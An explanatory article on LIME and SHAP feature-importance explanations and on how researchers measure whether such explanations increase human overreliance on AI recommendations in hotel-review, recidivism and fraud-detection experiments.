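# Feature-importance explanations and overreliance on AI recommendations in text classification, recidivism prediction and fraud detection

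## AI-assisted decisions and feature-importance explanations

A feature-importance explanation shows how much each input feature of a machine-learning model, such as a word, an age or a payment amount, raised or lowered one prediction. Designers of decision aids put these explanations beside a model's output when a person makes the final decision, as when a fraud analyst approves or declines a payment. The two best-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), work with almost any model. Researchers still disagree about whether seeing these explanations makes people better or worse at catching the model's mistakes.

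In experiments on this question, a model takes in a case and produces a label or a risk score, which is the AI recommendation. A person looks at the case and the recommendation and makes the final decision. Researchers can then classify each decision using the true outcome, such as whether the cardholder disputed the payment or the police rearrested the defendant. This outcome either becomes known later or is already in the records from which they took the case. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and several formulas exist for scoring it.

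People assisted by a good model often do better than unassisted people simply because the model is good. To measure the effect of explanations, researchers therefore need a recommendation-only condition, in which participants see the same recommendations without explanations. Complementary performance, where human and AI together decide more accurately than either does alone, is a more ambitious target but rarely achieved. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) cites many earlier experiments, including some on recidivism prediction and deceptive-review detection, in which assisted people outperformed unassisted people but seldom outperformed the model.

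### A review, a defendant, a payment

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and with it a common layout for explaining text classifications. The most influential words are highlighted in a different colour for each class, and a bar chart beside the text shows each word's weight. For example, a model might give the film review "Great cast, dull plot" a 0.40 probability of being positive and so recommend "negative". The explanation would show "great" in green with a bar of 0.30, and "dull" in red with a bar of 0.40 pointing the other way.

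In recidivism prediction, the screen shows a person's record and a question, which Wang and Yin (2021) worded as "Will this defendant reoffend within 2 years?" in *Are Explanations Helpful?* A typical profile, invented here as an example, would list an age of 23, four prior convictions and a drug charge, with the recommendation "will reoffend" below. In the explanation, a long bar for the prior convictions and a shorter one for age point towards reoffending, while a small bar for the drug charge points away from it.

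Many such profiles come from data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts in several US states have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with any new charges over the following two years. Researchers can train a small model on this public data and check every participant's answer against what happened.

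Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with a deployed model that scores an online retailer's payments. Most payments in such a system never reach a human. Analysts accept or decline only those whose score falls in a "review band", where the model is most uncertain and its score is therefore least useful to them. The analysts' screen listed six features in order of the size of their contribution, with those that raised the risk score in red and those that lowered it in green. It gave the feature names in plain language and converted the units (seconds into days, for instance). The system had 111 features, so the analysts did not see what the other 105 contributed to a score.

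### LIME: a straight line fitted near one case

A model that is too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses this to explain individual predictions without looking inside the model.

For a text, the program first turns the input into a list of words that it can switch on or off. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, feeds each copy to the model and records the score. Copies that stay close to the original get more weight than copies that have lost most of their words. The program then selects a handful of words and fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded scores, choosing the coefficients that minimise

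$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $z'$ is the copy's list of on and off words, $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls off. The bars show the fitted coefficients.

Suppose that only "great" and "dull" affect the model's score for the film review. The model scores the full text at 0.40, the text without "dull" at 0.80, the text without "great" at 0.10 and the text without either at 0.50. A linear formula that starts at 0.50, adds 0.30 for "great" and subtracts 0.40 for "dull" gives all four scores, so the explanation shows those two amounts as bars.

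Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. LIME also deletes features at random, so two runs on the same input can give somewhat different importance scores. Jesus and colleagues fixed the random seed for this reason and had LIME generate 5,000 altered copies of each payment.

### SHAP: dividing a score among its features

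SHAP starts from a problem in cooperative game theory, that of dividing a joint profit among people who contributed to it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount by which profit rises when she joins, averaged in a particular way over all the groups she might join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of employees and the model's output in the place of profit. If $F$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

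$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction comes from counting the orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the score when $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

A fraud model might use two features, the payment amount and whether the payment goes to a new address. Suppose its score is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.30 with only the amount known, 0.20 with only the new address known and 0.60 with both known.

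| Order of arrival | Amount adds | New address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, then address | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Address, then amount | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The amount receives 0.30 and the address 0.20. These add up to 0.50, the difference between the starting score of 0.10 (the base value) and the final score of 0.60.

That exact sum is one of three conditions from which Lundberg and Lee derive the formula. The second is that a missing feature receives nothing. The third is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's share must not shrink. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions, which LIME's weighting of copies does not guarantee. An ordinary unweighted line through the four fraud scores has the same slopes, 0.30 and 0.20,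 but it starts at 0.05 and reaches only 0.55 for the payment itself. Lundberg and Lee also found a weighting that corrects this and makes the regression return the Shapley values.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. With 111 features there are more than 10³³ subsets, so software samples them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Shapley values have still become the de facto standard for this kind of explanation, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight variants in a study with fraud analysts and other reviewers.

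### What counts as an absent feature

There can be eight variants because the formula leaves open how to handle an unknown input. Most models need a value for every input, so computing "the score with the address unknown" requires a rule for filling in the address.

One rule inserts a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the average. Chen, Covert and colleagues use a linear model of height, weight and gender to show how arbitrary a baseline of zero can be. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model that codes men as 1.

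The marginal rule draws replacement values from the whole dataset and averages the resulting scores, which can produce combinations of features that never occur in reality. The conditional rule draws only replacements that fit the features already known, which avoids impossible combinations but gives credit to features that merely correlate with the ones the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional rule still gave those seven non-zero attributions. They point out that an auditor checking for fairness could therefore conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it never uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule but, because conditional averages are hard to compute, approximated them by treating features as independent.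 Two programs that both use the name SHAP can therefore show different feature importances for the same payment.

Choosing a background to compare a transaction against is especially awkward in fraud detection, because no payment is clearly neutral. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained one transaction from a public card-fraud data set twice, once against a background of normal transactions and once against a background of frauds. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for simple models such as logistic regression, but were more sensitive to the background for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks.

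In the two-feature example, the choice of comparison group changes what the analyst sees. Suppose that ordinary payments score 0.10 on average and known frauds 0.80. The bars for a payment that scores 0.60 must add up to +0.50 when it is compared with ordinary payments, so the screen is mostly red. They must add up to −0.20 when it is compared with known frauds, so green outweighs red. Both screens explain the same score correctly, but analysts would probably react to them differently.

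### Explaining a prediction and justifying it

The Shapley formula does not use the outcome, so the score of 0.60 splits into 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 whether or not the payment later proves to be fraudulent. LIME's coefficients don't depend on the outcome either. Both methods explain how the model arrived at a prediction, but this does not justify believing it. For this payment, justification would require evidence that large orders to new addresses are fraudulent unusually often among customers like this one. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier theoretical work that separates how the model decides from how the task should be decided. Feature-importance explanations help only with how the model decides. To catch an error, people have to work out from their own knowledge how the task should be decided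 and compare the two.

The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested added short sentences, such as "Age value of 70 is high", which software derived from the Shapley values. On a screen, it is easy to read such a sentence as a colleague's reason for concern, although it only restates a bar in the chart.

The bars also don't show what causes the outcome. The 0.20 for a new address describes how the model's score changes when the address feature changes, not how moving house affects a person's likelihood of committing fraud. Ribeiro and colleagues found an extreme case in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. One of its influential words was "Posting", a part of the message header that has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

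Feature-importance bars also hide interactions between features. In the fraud example, the amount alone raises the score by 0.20 and the address alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two features, giving bars of 0.30 and 0.20. A second model with no interaction can have identical bars if it scores 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with the amount alone, 0.30 with the address alone and 0.60 with both. Sundararajan and Najmi call attributions "a kind of forced linearization" of the model. This can mislead an analyst who phones the customer, learns that she has moved house and subtracts the address bar from the score. The result, 0.40, is right for the second model, but the first model gives 0.30 without the address.

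### Why explanations might help, and why they might not

The argument for still showing explanations is that people can use knowledge the model lacks to reject predictions based on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

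This striking result concerns trust in a model as a whole, and an unusually bad model. Every student saw the pictures first without explanations and then with them, so there was no comparison group that looked twice without explanations. An analyst or a judge has to decide whether to accept a single prediction, and the same paper used simulated users to test that decision. The program labeled a quarter of the features untrustworthy, told the simulated user which ones, and had the user reject any prediction that would flip without them. LIME did very well in that test, but the simulated user was given knowledge that a real person would have to bring. Later experiments mainly set out to measure whether real people have that knowledge and use it.

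An example in the same paper hints at the opposite danger. An image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues counted it as a strength that the explanation increases trust in the classifier despite the wrong top label, since the mistake is a reasonable one. That is fair when assessing the network in general, but it is a problem for someone who has to decide what is in this picture, because the explanation makes a wrong answer more believable.

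In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments on three data sets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further, and made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and described the evidence as mixed, identifying several studies in which feature-importance explanations increased overreliance compared with showing the prediction alone.

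Bansal and colleagues observe that earlier studies found gains from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best human-AI team. When the AI is that strong, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones. This makes the earlier gains harder to interpret.

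## How overreliance is measured

A study can report higher accuracy with explanations even though its participants accepted more of the AI's mistakes. To find out whether this happened, researchers have to look at right and wrong recommendations separately and compute two rates:

$$O=\frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}},\qquad U=\frac{\text{right recommendations rejected}}{\text{all right recommendations}}.$$

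$O$ is the overreliance rate and $U$ is the underreliance rate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses "overreliance" in this sense.

Overreliance and underreliance rates mean little separately, because someone who rejects every recommendation has an overreliance rate of zero and an underreliance rate of 100%. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found a milder trade-off in *Does More Advice Help?*, where participants who always saw a second opinion next to the AI recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. Many researchers still report only one of the two rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate, but only eight reported an underreliance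 rate.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them. One group sees only the recommendations, and another also sees explanations.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Underreliance rate | 25% | 12.5% |
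| Overreliance rate | 50% | 75% |
| Agreement with the AI | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 70% | 75% |

In 100 cases, people with explanations make ten more correct decisions where the AI is right and five more errors where it is wrong, so accuracy rises by five percentage points. But they accept three quarters of the AI's mistakes, up from half without explanations. They are also worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They accept the right ones only 12.5 percentage points more often than the wrong ones, compared with 25 points without explanations.

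Whether accuracy goes up or down here depends on how good the AI is. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,(1-U)+(1-p)\,(1-O).$$

With the same two rates and an AI that is right half the time, these explanations lower accuracy from 62.5% to 56.25%. They raise accuracy if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time and lower it if the AI is right less often, even though people treat right and wrong recommendations the same way in every case.

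*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with explanations in ordinary language rather than feature importances. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The overreliance rate was 60.0% without explanations and 62.3% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined score for appropriate reliance improved, but according to the paper, this should not be read as evidence that the explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

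### What agreement, accuracy and trust leave out

Reliance is how people act on a recommendation, by accepting or rejecting it. Trust is their attitude towards the system, and decision quality is how good the final decisions are. Experiments on explanations have used all three as outcomes, sometimes as if they were interchangeable.

Overall agreement with the AI is the crudest measure of reliance, because it ignores which recommendations people accept. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine ten decisions in which the AI is right seven times and a person accepts seven recommendations. Agreement is 70% whichever seven she accepts, but she gets all ten decisions right if she accepts only the correct recommendations, and just four right if she accepts all three of the AI's mistakes.

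Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" in a looser sense, for people who agree with the AI more often than the AI is right. In the worked example, the recommendation-only group accepts half of the AI's mistakes, but it under-relies by this standard because it agrees with the AI in 70% of cases and the AI is right in 80%.

Accuracy looks like a better measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported it. The trouble is that blind agreement also raises accuracy whenever the AI is better than a coin toss. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens if people can't tell right from wrong recommendations at all and simply accept a share $A$ of them. Their expected accuracy is then

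$$(1-p)+(2p-1)\,A.$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who blindly accepts 70% of its recommendations would be right 62% of the time on average, and someone who blindly accepts 85% would be right 71% of the time. In the worked example, the group without explanations reached 70% accuracy, eight points better than blind acceptance at the same rate. The group with explanations reached 75%, only four points better than blind acceptance at its rate.

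Schoeffer and colleagues applied this baseline to part of *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, where participants with static explanations accepted 85.9% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. Their accuracy was 61.5%. Accepting the same share of recommendations at random would have given about 62.5%, so their choice of which ones to reject did not improve their accuracy.

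Trust questionnaires measure overreliance only indirectly. After participants have finished all the cases, researchers usually ask how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". One answer about the whole system can't show whether someone accepted the right recommendations and rejected the wrong ones. People also follow advisers they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who doubts the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option.

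In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher trust scores followed AI advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Participants with lower trust used the underlying evidence more. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that raises trust scores might therefore reduce checking.

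### Why researchers ask for an answer first

The overreliance rate also doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI to a wrong answer from people who would have made the same mistake on their own. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this difference matters ethically as well as statistically. A doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway.

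Their solution is to have participants answer each case alone, then see the recommendation, then give a final answer. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the recommendation agree, since nobody can tell there whom the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same exclusion. From the remaining cases Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}},$$

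$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}.$$

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on the other. They tested the ratios on explanations that highlight words in hotel reviews.

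In the worked example, suppose people working alone get 45 of the 80 cases right in which the AI is right and 15 of the 20 in which it is wrong, for a total of 60 out of 100. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer that matches the AI's recommendation.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 15 of 35 (43%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 15 (67%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

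People in the recommendation-only group accepted ten wrong recommendations, but in five of those cases they had already made the same mistake, so the AI changed their minds for the worse only five times. Their overreliance rate depends on the denominator. As a share of all wrong recommendations, it is 10 of 20, or 50%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases in which the first answer differed from a wrong recommendation, which gives 5 of 15, or 33%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the five changes by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right, which gives 5 of 50, or 10%. All three measures are called over-reliance, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the denominators match. The third measure also tends to fall as the AI becomes more accurate, even if people handle its mistakes no better.

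Schemmer's ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer agrees with the advice, so they can miss overreliance that the plain rate counts. For example, if an analyst is inclined to approve a fraudulent payment and the model also rates it as safe, the recommendation may stop her from looking again. Raees and Papangelis describe a less common approach, which they call the dominance view, that gives a separate name to each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Of their 22 experiments, two used this approach, ten used the plain rates and ten used Schemmer's ratios.

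If the recommendation is a number, such as a risk score, people can also move part of the way towards it. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the AI's. A person who goes from 40% to 50% after seeing a score of 80% has a weight of advice of 0.25. Like the agreement rate, the weight of advice does not measure whether moving was a good idea.

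### Asking first changes what people do

In what has become the standard design, participants give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Of the 22 studies in the 2026 review, 20 used this design and four showed the recommendation at once (some did both). But having to commit to an answer first seems to make people less willing to follow the AI.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave a verdict and a confidence score for every finding, but no explanation. Some radiologists saw these together with the image, while the others had to enter provisional diagnoses first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Although the AI was more accurate than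 the radiologists, the group that saw its verdicts at once gained very little from agreeing with it more, because they also accepted more of its errors. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made almost no difference.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje (2026) reports the same trade-off. Delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. However, Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment with lay participants in which answering before seeing the AI's advice had no effect, and another in which it improved accuracy only marginally.

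Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study recommendations that people see from the start. They argue that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgement, and that people may stick to their first guess. A fraud analyst, for instance, normally opens a payment because the model has already scored it. An overreliance rate from an experiment where people answer before seeing the recommendation is therefore probably too low for such a workplace. Comparing people with and without explanations is still fair if both groups answer first, but explanations may have a smaller effect than they would on people who haven't yet made up their minds.

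When participants see the AI's recommendation from the start, researchers can't know what a particular participant would have answered without it. They can only estimate, from a separate group, how often people get each case right on their own.

### Which groups to compare

An experiment on explanations needs people who decide alone, people who see only the AI's recommendation, and people who see the recommendation with an explanation. Researchers can compute the accuracy of the AI alone from the test cases, without participants.

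| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only and human alone | Does the recommendation help, and how much harm does it do where it is wrong? |
| Recommendation with explanation and recommendation only | What does the explanation add? |
| Human with AI and AI alone | Does the person improve on the AI's decisions? |
| Human alone and AI alone | Could blind agreement raise accuracy? |

In the worked example, people get 60% right alone, 70% with recommendations, and 75% with both recommendations and explanations. A researcher who had no recommendation-only group could credit explanations with the whole 15-point rise, although 10 points of it come from the recommendations. The researcher also needs to know the AI's own accuracy (80%) to see that accepting every recommendation would beat both groups. Vasconcelos and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both warn that some of the gains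 from explanations in earlier studies may have come from people accepting recommendations blindly.

The group that decides without the AI matters most for the cases the AI gets wrong. In the example, people answer 15 of those 20 cases correctly on their own, 10 after seeing the recommendation, and 5 after also seeing an explanation. The recommendation therefore reduces the number of correct answers by five, and the explanation reduces it by another five. The answers people give before seeing the recommendation can replace a separate group here, although people may not try as hard if they know they will get help.

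Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance, which requires people using the AI to outperform the AI alone. This is stricter than the usual case-by-case definition, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also gives. People can get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and still fall short of complementary performance, particularly if the AI is very accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that to outperform an AI, people must accept more than 80% of its recommendations if it is 90% accurate, and more than 40% if it is 70% accurate.

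*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a different benchmark, the best result possible from combining the person's information with the AI's.

### Test cases and the accuracy of the AI

An accurate AI makes few mistakes, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. If a participant sees 20 cases and the AI is right on 80% of them, only four recommendations are wrong, and each decision on those four changes the participant's overreliance rate by 25 percentage points. Researchers therefore often choose cases so that errors are more common than in normal use.

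Schemmer and colleagues used a model that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. Each participant judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on eight. This gives a better estimate of overreliance, but the accuracy of participants' final decisions in the experiment is a poor guide to their accuracy in normal use. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 50% in the experiment and about 86% outside it. In principle, researchers can correct for this by putting the measured rates and the model's normal accuracy into the formula for $p$, $U$ and $O$.

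That correction assumes that people would accept the same share of a model's mistakes if it made fewer, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on automation that is often wrong. Participants who see the model err half the time may well become suspicious, even without feedback, if some of the errors are obvious. Experiments with many errors could therefore understate overreliance on a model that is nearly always right.

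Which AI errors participants see also matters, because people can only catch an error if something about the case reveals it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can detect. If all errors were random, people would be most accurate if they accepted every recommendation from an AI that is better than they are, and a high overreliance rate would not indicate bad judgement. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately included many X-rays on which experts had disagreed, and people and AI may both be wrong on such cases. In seven of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review, researchers simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers choose where the AI errs, and those errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's.

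A single overreliance rate can combine two kinds of mistake, accepting the model's false alarms and accepting its misses. Only about 7% of the possible findings in Fogliato's X-rays were present, so a radiologist who marked everything as absent would have been about 93% accurate. Fraud is also rare. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15 honest payments and misses five frauds, and an analyst accepts three of the false alarms and all five misses. Her overreliance rate is 8 of 20, or 40%, but she has caught none of the frauds the model missed.

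## Text classification experiments with highlighted words

Text suits research on feature-importance explanations because the features are words that participants have to read anyway. Researchers can colour the influential words in the text itself, so participants don't have to match a separate bar chart to the case. From 2018 on, researchers ran such experiments on fake hotel reviews, product reviews, toxic comments and short biographies. They recruited lay participants online and used classifiers that were small by today's standards.

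Highlighted words raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points in an experiment on fake reviews, but did not raise it in experiments on beer reviews and biographies. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if one separates the cases where the AI's recommendation was right from those where it was wrong.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task that people are bad at. Half of the 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine and came from TripAdvisor. Paid online workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. The model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up one learned weight for each word, and it classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace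 for small online tasks. They practised on three reviews and then judged 20. Each condition had 80 participants, who earned a bonus for every right answer.

The explanation highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in blue, with darker shades for larger weights. It did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because some groups saw highlights without a recommendation, and showing this would have revealed the prediction to them.

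| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review alone | 51.1% |
| Recommendation only | 61.9% |
| Recommendation and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Recommendation and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People working alone did no better than chance, and highlights without a recommendation improved their accuracy only slightly. One participant described matching a pattern from the practice reviews, where the fake one used "my" and "I" often. Highlights appeared very effective when shown with a recommendation, adding 10.6 percentage points to accuracy, almost as much as telling people explicitly how accurate the model was.

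This gain doesn't mean that participants got better at spotting the model's mistakes. Lai and Tan also report that people with highlights agreed with the model on 78.7% of the reviews (they call this share "trust"). Accuracy and agreement both include the right recommendations that people accept, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong ones:

$$\text{accuracy}-\text{agreement}=(1-p)(1-2O).$$

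Participants with highlights were correct in 72.5% of cases and agreed with the model in 78.7%. The model was right in 87% of cases ($p = 0.87$). This implies that participants accepted roughly 74% of the wrong recommendations (the overreliance rate, $O$) and 79% of the right ones.

The published results imply that overreliance in the recommendation-only group was below 66%. If those participants had accepted right and wrong recommendations equally often, their accuracy of 61.9% would mean that they accepted 66% of each, but every group that saw recommendations accepted the right ones somewhat more often. On these figures, highlights raised overreliance by about eight points or more. The size of the increase is uncertain because each group made only about 200 judgements on wrong recommendations. The difference in how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations was statistically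 significant in only two of the five groups, and it was not significant in the group with real highlights.

One of those two groups saw random highlights, with the same number of words coloured as in the real explanation. These participants still agreed with the model significantly more often than people who saw only the recommendation. Agreement was 73.4% with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones, so which words were highlighted also had some effect.

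In another test, Lai and Tan told participants that the model was only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. These participants were still more accurate than people who were told nothing about the model's accuracy, because they followed it more often. The effect largely vanished when participants also read that such a model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". When people have no idea of the answer, almost any extra detail beside a recommendation seems to make them more willing to accept it.

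### Teaching people what the words mean

The word "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake review in this data set. People who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Readers are unlikely to work this out just from seeing "Chicago" highlighted. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, therefore gave participants a short tutorial before the test. Some read guidelines from earlier research, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more detail about rooms and locations. Others worked through ten example reviews with highlights, and some did both.

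The tutorials helped a little. In the first of three experiments, each with 480 participants, people who took a tutorial but got no help during the test reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the SVM. Only two of the five tutorials, the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples, were significantly better than no tutorial. In a small earlier laboratory study, all 12 people who saw examples were confused about why the words counted as deceptive or genuine.

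In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and the groups differed in the help they got during the test. Highlighting words in a single colour made no significant difference to accuracy. Highlighting them in green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive" raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the model's recommendation did not significantly improve it further. Lai and colleagues see this as good for human agency, since people did about as well without the recommendation. But with a linear model, the colours nearly reveal the recommendation, because someone who sees mostly dark red words can guess that the model's prediction is "deceptive".

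Every group that saw recommendations also saw highlights, so the experiment can't show how highlights affect overreliance. Participants who saw recommendations accepted right ones significantly more often than wrong ones, whereas most of these gaps were not significant in the earlier experiment. The tutorial may have helped, but it is hard to be sure without an untrained group for comparison.

The third experiment compared highlights from two models without showing participants any recommendations. BERT, a neural language model, classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, more than the SVM did. But people did better with the SVM's highlights than with those that LIME produced for BERT. They did worst with highlights based on BERT's attention weights, internal values that have no sign and so can't show which label a word supports. A more accurate model can therefore give less useful explanations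 if its influential words make less sense to a reader.

Schemmer and colleagues also used fake hotel reviews, but gave as many wrong recommendations as right ones, so accepting more of both could not raise accuracy. Their test was therefore stricter than Lai and Tan's. Highlighted words raised relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after receiving correct advice. This is evidence of less underreliance, but it doesn't show that highlights help people reject wrong advice.

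### Product reviews that people can judge themselves

Two of the three data sets that Bansal and colleagues used consisted of beer reviews and Amazon book reviews. Participants had to decide whether each review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a neural language model similar to BERT, and picked 50 unambiguous reviews from each data set so that the model classified 42 correctly and eight incorrectly.

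About 100 Mechanical Turk workers in each condition judged all 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they had been right. They earned an extra bonus for an accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by accepting every recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested several kinds of highlights:

- words that LIME found to support the recommendation;
- those words together with words for the opposite verdict, in a second colour;
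- an "adaptive" version that showed both sides only when the model's confidence was below its median;
- the adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand.

In the main study, people working alone reached 82% accuracy on beer reviews, and the model reached 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw supporting words reached 88%. None of the versions changed overall accuracy significantly on either data set.

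The comparison group saw the model's confidence score along with its recommendation, and the score was informative. The model made seven mistakes on the 25 reviews where it was less confident and one on the other 25. Participants could therefore use the score to judge roughly which recommendations to doubt, without any explanation. Failing to improve on this baseline is weaker evidence against highlights than failing to improve on a recommendation alone would be.

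For beer reviews, highlighting supporting words raised accuracy where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong, leaving the average unchanged. With 42 right recommendations and eight wrong ones, a gain of one percentage point on the right ones offsets a loss of five on the wrong ones. A pilot with a simpler model (logistic regression) and 50 workers per condition had shown the same pattern.

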